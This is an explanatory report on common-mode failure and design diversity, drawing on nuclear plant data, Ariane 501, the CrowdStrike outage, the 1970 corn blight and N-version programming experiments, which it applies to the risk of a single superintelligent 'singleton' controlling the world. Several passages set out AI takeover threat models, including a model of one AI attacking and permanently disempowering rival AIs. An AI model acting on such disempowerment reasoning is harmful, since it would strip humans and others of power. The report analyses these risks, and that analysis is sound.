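# Common-Mode Failure and the Loss of Design Diversity When One System Controls Everything

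## What are common-mode failure and a singleton?

Engineers protect aircraft, nuclear reactors and data centres through redundancy, which means installing more components than the task needs so that some can fail without the system failing. A spare makes the system safer only if it does not fail together with the part it replaces. A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause disables several components at once. When that happens, a system with many spares may be no safer than one with a single part.

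Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and on world government have extended this worry from machines to civilisation. If one superintelligent system, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, ran the whole world, a flaw in that system might be a flaw in everything it ran, and there would be no second civilisation to fall back on. This argument relies on ideas from reliability engineering, so the engineering comes first.

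### Why spares work

A machine with two power supplies, either of which can run it alone, stops only when both fail. If each supply has a probability p of failing in a given month, the probability that both fail is p × p. When p is 0.001, this happens about once in a million months. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that knowing one component has failed does not change the odds that another has.

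A computer can fail by giving a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a dead power supply. One backup is then not enough, because a mismatch between two computers shows that something is wrong but not which computer is at fault. With three computers, a circuit can use majority voting, comparing the outputs and passing on whichever answer at least two of them share. The circuit can also switch off the outvoted computer, after which it can still detect a mismatch between the remaining two but can no longer resolve it.

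How much safety does the vote buy? Let each of the three computers have a probability p of failing during a flight, and let the system go down when two or more fail. Exactly two can fail in three different ways, since any one of the three may be the survivor, and each way has probability p²(1 − p). All three fail with probability p³. Adding these up gives

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

When p is 0.001, the result is about 0.000003. A single computer would fail on one flight in a thousand, and the voting trio would fail on about one in 330,000. The gain comes from squaring a small number, so it shrinks as the components get worse. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, so three computers are no better than one. Above 0.5, three computers voting are more likely to fail than one.

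These figures assume that the computers fail independently. Suppose that on one flight in ten thousand a lightning surge knocks out all three together. The chance of losing the system rises from 0.000003 to about 0.000103, some 34 times higher, and nearly all of it now comes from the surge. Adding more computers helps little. With five computers and a majority of three, the independent part of the risk falls to about one in a hundred million, but the total stays at about one in ten thousand. Because a rare shared cause can limit the safety of the whole system, engineers try to estimate the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its duplicates at the same time.

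### Random wear and design faults

Some shared causes lie outside the components. Two power supplies may be plugged into the same wall socket, or a technician may make the same calibration error on every channel. Engineers guard against these causes through separation, using different sockets, physical barriers, or backup buildings many miles apart.

Causes inside the components are harder to deal with. Parts that wear out fail at scattered times, because heat, friction and chemistry affect each one a little differently. Unless they share some stress, one worn bearing is little evidence that the next is worn. A design fault, however, is present in every copy built from the same design. Software failures are all of this kind, because a program does not wear out and fails only through mistakes in its design or code. If three computers run the same faulty program on the same input, all three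 return the same wrong answer, and the voting circuit passes it on because they agree.

A design fault can lie dormant for years and becomes a failure only when something triggers it, such as an unusual sequence of sensor readings, an operator's command given out of order, a calendar date or an electrical disturbance. Identical computers working side by side receive the same readings and often follow the same clock, so whatever triggers the fault in one is likely to trigger it in all of them within moments. Faults can come from wrong requirements, from failing to allow for extreme conditions, or from mistakes in building what the requirements described. Testing removes many of them, but nobody can test a complex design on every input and in every state, so some survive. In this report, a hidden flaw is a fault in a system's design, goals or beliefs that has not yet shown itself.

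Engineers count common-mode failures as concurrent when the interval between them is too short for repairs, even if they don't happen at the same instant. Many technical standards now prefer the term "common-cause failure" and keep "common-mode" for cases in which the components also fail in the same way. The older, wider sense of "common-mode" is the useful one here, because a flaw in a system that runs the world might do one kind of damage in a hospital and a different kind in an army.

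The standard remedy for shared design faults is design diversity, which means doing the same job with components of different design so that one design fault does not disable all of them. A reactor's protection system might pair relays with solid-state electronics, or electrical signals with pneumatic ones. It might trip the reactor on two different measurements, or use equipment from different manufacturers and design teams. For software, several teams can write the same program separately, and the system then votes on the outputs of the different versions. This is called N-version programming. Diversity costs money and adds complexity. When one American nuclear plant modernised its digital safety systems, regulators' concern about shared faults delayed the licence considerably, and they eventually required additional diverse systems. The industry has no agreed measure of how much diversity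 is enough.

### Singletons and plural worlds

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

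The definition is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if no other entity were powerful enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no headquarters. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency in his sense. A moral code could also be a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another, and if enough of them watched for breaches that outsiders found it in their interest to join. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach. Every form of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no participant wants but none can quit unilaterally.

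Bostrom says that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many kinds of people and institutions pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A superintelligent singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it, and it might even increase its own internal diversity if that served its goals. The term therefore means that one decision-maker has final authority, however varied the world under it may be. This report is concerned with singletons that have a superintelligent system at the top.

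The alternative to a singleton is a plural world, with several powers, none able to overrule all the others. Writers on AI usually call the two arrangements unipolar and multipolar, with many possibilities in between. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favours exploring decentralised futures, describes one extreme as a single superintelligence under a global authority that keeps order by surveillance and enforcement, and the other as a diverse network of AI agents, humans and hybrids cooperating under shared norms. A few governments, each with its own national AI project, would fall somewhere in the middle.

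Why would anyone expect a singleton in the first place? Bostrom pointed to the long historical movement from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and to the chance that some agency would gain a decisive technological lead and use it to stop others from catching up. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the second route into a simple model, in which an "attack" is any action by one AI that permanently disempowers another that has not yet prepared a defence. Three durations decide the outcome: the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack (AT), the time the second AI needs to prepare its defence (DT), and the time by which the second lags behind the first (LT). One power prevails when

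AT < LT + DT.

If lag averages 60 units of time, attack 6 and defence 3, with modest variation around each, a single winner is almost certain. If lag averages 15, attack 30 and defence 3, the probability of a single winner drops to about 0.003. The model is deliberately simple and assumes that an attack made in time always succeeds. The two philosophers make only a provisional case about the real values, but it leans towards a single winner. They think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack, and also fairly likely that the lag exceeds the attack time. In their model, either condition is enough to produce a single winner.

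### The argument in steps

With these ideas in hand, the worry about a singleton can be laid out as an argument.

1. One system runs everything. A single superintelligence makes, or can override, the decisions that matter in every domain, from power grids and food supply to weapons and law.
2. The parts of that system share a design and a set of assumptions. It may operate as a great many copies in different places, but the copies have the same goals, the same beliefs about the world and the same blind spots, much as three identical computers have the same program.
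3. Some flaw remains hidden. Its designers, its testers and the system's own checks on itself all miss at least one fault, which does no harm until the right conditions arrive.
4. The flaw shows itself everywhere at once. Conditions that trigger it in one part also trigger it in the others, before anyone has time to make repairs.
5. Nobody outside is left to recover. When a power station fails, engineers with working equipment can come from somewhere else. A singleton has no such somewhere else, because everyone who might put things right lives inside its domain and depends on it.
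6. A plural world would have contained it. Containment means keeping a failure within the part of the world where it began. With several powers of different design, the flaw would have disabled one of them, and the rest would have carried on and been able to help, resist or replace it.

The conclusion is that putting one system in control turns a single flaw into a catastrophe for everybody, and that this is a reason to prefer a world of many powers. The sixth step differs from the others because it compares a singleton with a world of many powers. Somebody could believe that a hidden flaw would ruin a singleton and still think a world of many powers more dangerous, for example because those powers might go to war.

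Bostrom made an early version of the argument when he observed that states can turn bad too, but if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, and "all the eggs are in one basket." In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson listed among the costs of global governance that it becomes "a single point of failure for the globe". A single point of failure is closely related to common-mode failure, but it has no spare, whereas in a common-mode failure the spares exist and fail together. A singleton might suffer from either, depending on whether one thinks of it as one machine or as many copies. Hanson also argues, in Overcoming Bias' *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, that when one power in a decentralised world destroys itself, others tend to take over its place and resources. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* raises the concern that concentrating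 technological capability at one point makes catastrophic accidents more likely and attracts attack and extortion. A post on totalitarianism by Econlib (2005) argues that movement towards world government is the great political danger, because rival states put pressure on totalitarian ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that a world with several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than a world with one, though they hesitate mainly because the superintelligences might be in persistent conflict.

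Some of the same people also raise doubts. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an internal ecology of different societies, which would reduce the hazard he describes. In a passage quoted by a commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he also argues that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many "civilizational vulnerabilities", and that the strength of this argument depends on how probable the vulnerabilities are. He has in mind a biological technology so powerful that one malicious user could kill billions, a danger that having many independent powers might do nothing to contain. A reader who replied to Hanson's post on collective suicide pointed out that nuclear-armed states can already threaten everybody, so it might be safer to reduce the number of actors with that capability, which a world government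 could do.

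## How often do identical components fail together?

The case against a singleton rests on the assumption that a flaw in one part of the system will soon appear in all the others. Engineers have measured how often this happens to duplicated pumps, valves and generators. Investigators have also traced such failures step by step in a rocket, in millions of office computers and in a national corn crop.

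### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes. They take a component's probability of failure, p, and split it in two. A share β, the beta factor, comes from causes that also disable the component's twin. The remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect only that component. A pair can then fail together because a shared cause strikes, which has probability βp, or because two separate causes happen to coincide, which has probability ((1 − β)p)². Adding the two gives

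P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Let p be 0.001 and β be 0.05. The shared term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and the coincidence term is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. Their sum is about 0.00005, so the pair fails together about once in 20,000 demands. If the failures were independent, this would happen once in a million demands. A beta factor of only 5 per cent therefore makes joint failure about fifty times more likely. If one component has already failed, the chance that its twin has failed too is about 5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for independent components.

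As with the lightning surge, extra spares help little because the shared cause disables them too. Better components reduce shared failures less than coincidental ones, because halving p cuts the coincidence term to a quarter but only halves the shared term.

Shared causes account for most joint failures when βp is larger than p², that is, when β is larger than p. More reliable components have a smaller p, so a smaller β is enough. If a superintelligence ran the world through many copies of itself, and each copy rarely made mistakes, nearly all simultaneous failures of many copies would come from something they shared.

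The model's main simplification is to assume that a shared cause always disables every identical component. A real cause may disable only two pumps out of four, so analysts use alpha factors for larger groups. These are the shares of all failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

### What nuclear plants have recorded

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), an Idaho National Laboratory report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimates these shares from events at American power plants. An event counts as a common-mode failure in the database if two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or degrade from a single shared cause, close enough together to put the plant's safety task in doubt. Failures that start in equipment outside the component don't count.

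The counting involves judgement, because components often degrade without failing outright. Analysts score each event for how badly the components degraded, how close together the failures came and how confident they are that the cause was shared. Three degraded pumps might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

Averaging across all component types, the two researchers found that 2 per cent of failure events in pairs of components disabled both, in data from 1997 to 2015. For 1991 to 2005, the figure was 4 per cent. In groups of three, all three failed in about 0.5 per cent of events, down from 0.9 per cent. The 2 per cent is an alpha factor, which is a share of events, and must be converted to get a beta factor, which is a share of component failures. In a hundred events, 98 disable one component and two disable both, which makes 102 component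 failures, of which four are shared. The beta factor is therefore about 0.04. The older data give about 0.08, so the 0.05 in the worked example is realistic.

The rates vary widely around the averages. When motor-driven pumps failed to start between 2006 and 2020, an estimated 1 per cent or so of events disabled both pumps in a pair, based on four common-mode events and some 340 independent ones. For travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, the share was about 15 per cent when harsh environmental conditions clogged them, which corresponds to a beta factor of roughly 0.27. Screens side by side in the same water share their main hazard, and more careful manufacturing can't remove it.

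Common-mode failures at American plants have also become much rarer. Ma and Kvarfordt count about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures, in which every component in the group failed fully at nearly the same time, fell from five a year to one every two years. Of the 405 events in the whole period, 69 were complete failures.

Design was the most frequent cause across all the events, but environment, human error and design caused similar numbers of the complete failures. The most common defence the analysts identified was a change to maintenance. Greater diversity of equipment ranked fourth for all events and third for complete failures. Judging by this record, engineers can reduce shared failures a good deal without giving up identical components.

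Some of these estimates rest on very little data. For many combinations of component, system and type of failure, the latest fifteen years contain no common-mode failures and at most one independent failure. Estimates from so little data would be at or very close to the industry average, so Ma and Kvarfordt dropped these combinations from the update. One correction shows the effect of having so little data. The first edition's estimates for certain backup feedwater pumps included plants with only one such pump, where a joint failure is impossible. Once the researchers removed those plants, only five remained, with no joint failures and at most one independent failure. The estimated share of double failures rose from 0.6 to 2 per cent, which is the industry average.

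Too few of these events occur in any one country to show all the ways they arise, so several countries began pooling their records in 1994. This became the *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency took on in 1997. The current ninth phase ends in December 2026.

All these figures are for plant hardware. Identical programs share every design fault, so the beta factor for a software fault is close to 1 whenever all the copies receive the input that triggers it.

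### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute after ignition. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software to measure its attitude and movement. The main computer steered using measurements from one unit while the other ran as a backup, and would switch to the backup if the first failed.

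The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, to save time if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number never came near that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

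About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence started, the number grew too large to convert, and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The computer processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees into the airflow and broke up.

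Both units failed, although they were physically healthy, and the mission could not recover because a unit cannot work out its attitude again in flight after a shutdown. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any error of this kind. That rule makes sense for random hardware faults, since a sound backup can take over, and the Board blamed it on a culture within the Ariane programme of planning only for such faults. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the three had a safe margin.

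A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the fault, but the specification for the units did not include that rocket's trajectory. The Board recommended realistic testing, outside reviewers and units that keep sending their best estimate after an error. Its fourteen recommendations do not include a second unit of a different design.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

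CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company frequently sends computers running Falcon small updates that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed computers around the world.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the flaw had been in the software since February. A new template for detecting attacks defined 21 input fields, but the code that used the template supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because in every test and early update the 21st field contained a wildcard, an entry that matches anything, so the program never looked up a value for it. Four updates using the template worked normally in March and April. The July update specified an actual value for the 21st field, and computers that received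 it crashed when they tried to read past the end of a 20-item list.

CrowdStrike used a program to check updates before release, and the bad file passed. The program compared the file with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, so it relied on the same mistaken number as the update. A check like this can miss the errors it shares with the thing it checks.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or Windows computers that were offline during that time. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. The damage was much larger than that percentage suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

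Customers could already choose to run the main Falcon software one or two versions behind the latest, and CrowdStrike released new versions in stages. Neither precaution applied to the small updates, which went out at the same time to every online Windows computer with version 7.11 or later. Some customers therefore had a mixture of versions that were all vulnerable to the same bad file. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages too, which gives engineers time to find a fault before it reaches every computer.

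Withdrawing the file did not revive computers that were already crashing, since some could not stay online long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to fix each machine by hand unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. The flaw spread in a little over an hour, but the repair took ten days and required many people whose own tools still worked.

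### The corn blight of 1970

Biological populations can share a flaw too. Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines, and they must stop the seed-bearing line from pollinating itself. Workers used to pull off its tassels by hand. From the early 1960s companies avoided this labour by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which kept the plants from making working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of American corn had the Texas type.

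The corn hybrids had different nuclear genes but nearly the same cytoplasm everywhere, so the crop did not look uniform. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes Art Hooker, one of the University of Illinois scientists who later traced the problem, writing in the spring of 1970 that breeders used many different inbred lines and that the hybrids varied genetically.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had until then done little harm in the United States. A new race of the fungus was unusually virulent on plants with Texas cytoplasm. According to Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017), scientists had found the mutation in the Philippines in 1961, and it appeared in the American Corn Belt in 1969. A popular account by Webgrower follows the outbreak from southern Florida in February 1970 to heavy infestations in Alabama and Mississippi in May. Wind carried the spores, and warm, wet weather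 favoured them. By the end of the summer the disease had reached Minnesota.

The 1970 blight reduced the crop by about 15 per cent by Bruns's estimate and about 16 per cent according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024). AgWeb puts the loss at 25 per cent, but even that is far below the share of the crop that was vulnerable. An analysis of county yields on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog found severe losses in the south-east, while many northern and western counties had a normal or good year. A shared weakness causes failure only where the trigger arrives, and the fungus did not reach every field in time or in force. An electronic update can quickly reach every system that shares a weakness.

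Recovery came from seed without the Texas cytoplasm. Companies went back to pulling tassels by hand, and the resulting hybrids yielded less but resisted the disease. NDSU's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* credits them with saving the following harvest. The epidemic lasted one season, but it would have been much harder to end if breeders had kept no other seed. Critics of a singleton expect it to leave a whole civilisation similarly without alternatives.

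### What famous accidents leave out

Ariane 501, CrowdStrike and the corn blight are a selected sample, because failures attract inquiries and working backups do not. They show how a shared flaw spreads, but not how often one does. The same inertial software had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure, and farmers had grown corn with Texas cytoplasm for years before the new fungus arrived.

The nuclear figures include a count of failures that affected only one component, which makes them a better guide to frequency. But fifteen years of routine breakdowns reveal little about a cause that strikes once in a century. The database also requires an event to occur within one plant, so it does not treat a design fault across the whole industry as one large event. A hidden flaw in a world-governing system would be both rare and widespread, and neither record gives a frequency for failures of that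 kind.

### Is one well-kept design safer than many?

Computer security researchers have argued about software monoculture since 2003, when Dan Geer and colleagues published the position paper *CyberInsecurity*. A software monoculture is a population of computers that all run the same software. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) compared it to a field planted with one crop, which needs ever more energy and fertiliser to survive. A writer at the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) explained that popular software suffers more from viruses and worms because attackers prefer common targets and because a worm that picks computers at random succeeds more often when most of them run the program it exploits.

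Splitting computers between two designs may not be enough to stop a worm. Suppose each infected computer tries to infect five others before someone cleans it, and a fraction f of computers run the vulnerable program. Each infection then leads to 5f new ones, so the outbreak dies out only if f is below one fifth. With two equally common designs, only one of them vulnerable, each infection leads to 2.5 more and the worm still spreads. Stopping it would take more than five equally common designs.

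This supports an argument against calls for diversity that Schneier (2010) makes in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. South American potato farmers grow hundreds of varieties, but an organisation might at most run two operating systems or buy routers from three vendors, and he thinks two designs are little better than one. He also argues that expertise is scarce, and that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less skilled administrators. In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier argues that a mixed network may also give an intruder more ways in, because it is roughly as secure as its weakest component.

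Whether the weakest component decides the outcome depends on what an organisation is trying to prevent. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking any given design. With one design, the organisation has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. With two designs that fail independently, the chance of losing both falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 19 per cent. Two designs are therefore safer if the main concern is a total shutdown, while a single design is safer if even one stolen file would be unacceptable.

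Two designs can be riskier than one if they are poorly maintained. If running both spreads the staff so thin that each design has a 40 per cent chance of falling, the chance of losing both is 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the single well-kept design. The break-even point is about 32 per cent, the square root of 10 per cent. Above that, two designs are worse on both counts. Even this calculation favours diversity, because it assumes that the two fail independently. The same trade-off applies to a singleton. If its builders gave one system all the care that rivals would have divided among several, it might be less likely to fail disastrously than all the rival systems together, but they might not take that care.

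The "single most head-scratching question," Geer wrote in ACM Queue, is whether making all computers alike helps or harms security.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) took a position between the two camps. They examined how attackers would react to different defences and concluded that the conventional warning against monoculture oversimplifies. They considered it sensible to run one design everywhere and combine it with automated diversity, in which software makes each copy slightly different. For example, a system might shuffle where each copy of a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attack built for one copy fails on another. Organisations would then have only one design to maintain without giving attackers millions of identical targets.

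Automated diversity protects against attackers who need to know details that the shuffling changes, but not against errors in what the program is meant to do. Ariane's two units would still have failed with their memory shuffled, because both would have had to store the same number in a space too small for it. Protecting against that kind of error requires versions with different logic, which N-version programming aims to provide.

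## Do separately written programs fail independently?

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed N-version programming with Liming Chen in the late 1970s. In this method, separate teams write versions of the same program without talking to one another, in the hope that they will rarely make the same mistake.

If separately written programs fail independently, the arithmetic for three voting computers also works for software. By the mid-1980s engineers were relying on this. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways ran a pair of programs for its signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red when the results differed. Some enthusiasts argued that voting would allow each version to be less reliable, and someone even proposed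 buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, suspected that people working separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. Earlier experiments could not settle the question. In two of them, the researchers counted a pair of programs as correct whenever they agreed, so a mistake they shared could have gone unnoticed.

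### The launch-interceptor experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students in senior and graduate classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from one specification. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It checked a set of radar echoes against 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal.

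The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email. The specification had already been used in an earlier experiment by other researchers, which had provided a chance to remove its ambiguities. Each student received 15 worked examples. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

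All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson checked each program's results against those of a 28th program, which had already come through several million tests. Each run produced 241 intermediate and final results, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure. Knight and Leveson estimated that the million cases equaled about twenty years of use, because each represented an unusual event that might occur every ten minutes with a real radar.

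Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and at least three did on 704 of these. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some coincident failures would happen by chance even if the programs were independent. If one program fails a times in a million and another fails b times, independence predicts that they will fail together on about a × b / 1,000,000 inputs. The prediction for the whole experiment is the sum of this quantity over all 351 possible pairs. There is a shortcut, which takes the square of the total number of failures (18,962), subtracts the sum of the squares of the individual counts (104,214,398), and halves the result:

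½ × (18,962² − 104,214,398) / 1,000,000 ≈ 127.7.

This slightly overcounts, because an input on which three programs fail is counted as three pairs. Correcting for that gives about 127, a tenth of the actual number. *Reliability via N-version programming*, a Shape of Code blog post that recalculates the 1986 results, also gives 127.

Knight and Leveson used a z-score to measure the gap between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. With an expected count of 127, the standard deviation is about √127, or 11.3, so an excess of 1,128 is about 100 standard deviations. The published value is 100.51, which implies an expected count nearer 126. A z-score of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

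Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on 0.3 inputs, which means probably never. They failed together 323 times, so every input that made program 8 fail also made program 20 fail. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so students having the same teachers probably doesn't explain the shared faults.

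### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults found in only one program included ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to assign a value on one path through a function, which caused 607 failures. Another typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures.

Most of the shared faults were subtler, and the paper explains two of them. Several launch conditions require comparing angles, and four programmers compared their cosines instead. This gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine changes so slowly that two different angles can have the same rounded cosine.

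The other fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by choosing one point as a corner and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two points are on the same side of the corner, and 180 degrees if the corner is between them. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, since the rest of their code differed. The first program failed every time the second did.

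Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to an ambiguous specification. They suggested that compilers and tests catch most random slips, so the faults that remain tend to come from misconceptions that many people share. They also suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others. Mathematicians had begun to build a model of coincident failure from this idea.

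Counting shared faults is a poor way to predict coincident failures. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson later found that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs also caused failures on the same inputs.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

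The critics mainly claimed that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They described the 27 programs as the work of "classroom programmers" following no set development method, and considered 200 acceptance cases far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing before the acceptance test, which only checked that the programs were fit to study. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in the earlier UCLA experiment that published comparable figures. Knight and Leveson admitted the comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

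Critics of Knight and Leveson also cited a later UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that this result counted faults, while voting depends on failures, and that nobody had tested whether the six programs failed independently. They also questioned how different the programs were, because the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, while their own left these choices to the programmers.

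Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure, which counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed and the voter could detect that there was no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is required has failed. Which side is right depends on the system's job. The signals at Gothenburg could turn red and the A310 had backup procedures, so a detected disagreement was safe. An aircraft that needs continuous control has no such option, and neither does a government that must make a decision during an emergency. The objection did not change the finding, because a later analysis that voted on each of the 241 results separately gave the same figures.

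A NASA-led study was the best test of whether a more disciplined process would change the outcome. According to *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, twenty teams of two at four universities wrote programs to process data from an aircraft-style inertial measurement unit with spare sensors. The teams submitted more than 200 questions about the specification. David Eckhardt and colleagues published the analysis in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Knight and Leveson report that the development method was close to the one UCLA used, that Kelly belonged to the group, and that the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

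The critics had a point about testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports another set of tests, on twenty programs that did the same job, which identified 61 distinct faults. Fewer than 12 per cent were correlated. Most of these shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have found them easily. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Good testing may remove many shared faults, but it is least useful against a misunderstanding that the testers share. In an experiment with eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures.

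### How much does voting still gain?

Separately written programs can still be useful when they do not fail independently, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. Voting among three different student programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004, whereas voting among three identical copies would not have reduced it.

*N-version Design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives more precise figures for the same data. Single programs failed about 698 times per million inputs and trios 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed only about once per million inputs (the 127.7 expected pairs divided by 351, times the three pairs in a trio), an improvement of about 640-fold.

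A large part of the 19-fold gain came from outvoting one bad program, which produced slightly more than half of all 18,962 failures. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it, the average failure rate fell from 698 to 354 per million for single programs but only from 37 to 32 for trios, so the improvement shrank to 11-fold. Voting is good at correcting a version that fails on its own, and many of the remaining failures are shared between versions.

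The reply to the critics gives average failure rates for the NASA study of 0.006 for single programs and 0.0002 for trios, which would be a 30-fold improvement. Littlewood and colleagues list results for six operating conditions, some with simulated broken sensors, and the improvement ranged from about twofold to 64-fold. A plain average over the six conditions gives the same 0.006 for single programs but about 0.00045 for trios, a 13-fold improvement. The difference between the 30-fold and 13-fold figures probably depends on how the conditions are weighted, so the 30-fold figure should be treated with some caution.

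### Many versions or one good version?

A developer with a fixed budget could write three programs or spend all the money on making one better. Les Hatton compared these options in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997) and concluded that several diverse versions were significantly more reliable than even a state-of-the-art single version, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

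Hatton accepted that versions share failures, but his argument assumed that the advantage of a trio over a single program would grow as the programs improved. To examine this assumption, Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set one at a time. The advantage fell from 19-fold to sevenfold after four removals, then climbed unevenly to 92-fold when twelve programs were left. Littlewood and colleagues read this as broadly in line with Hatton's assumption. The NASA data showed the opposite pattern. A trio was only about twice as good as a single program in the condition where single programs were most reliable, but 12 and 64 times as good in the two conditions where they were least reliable.

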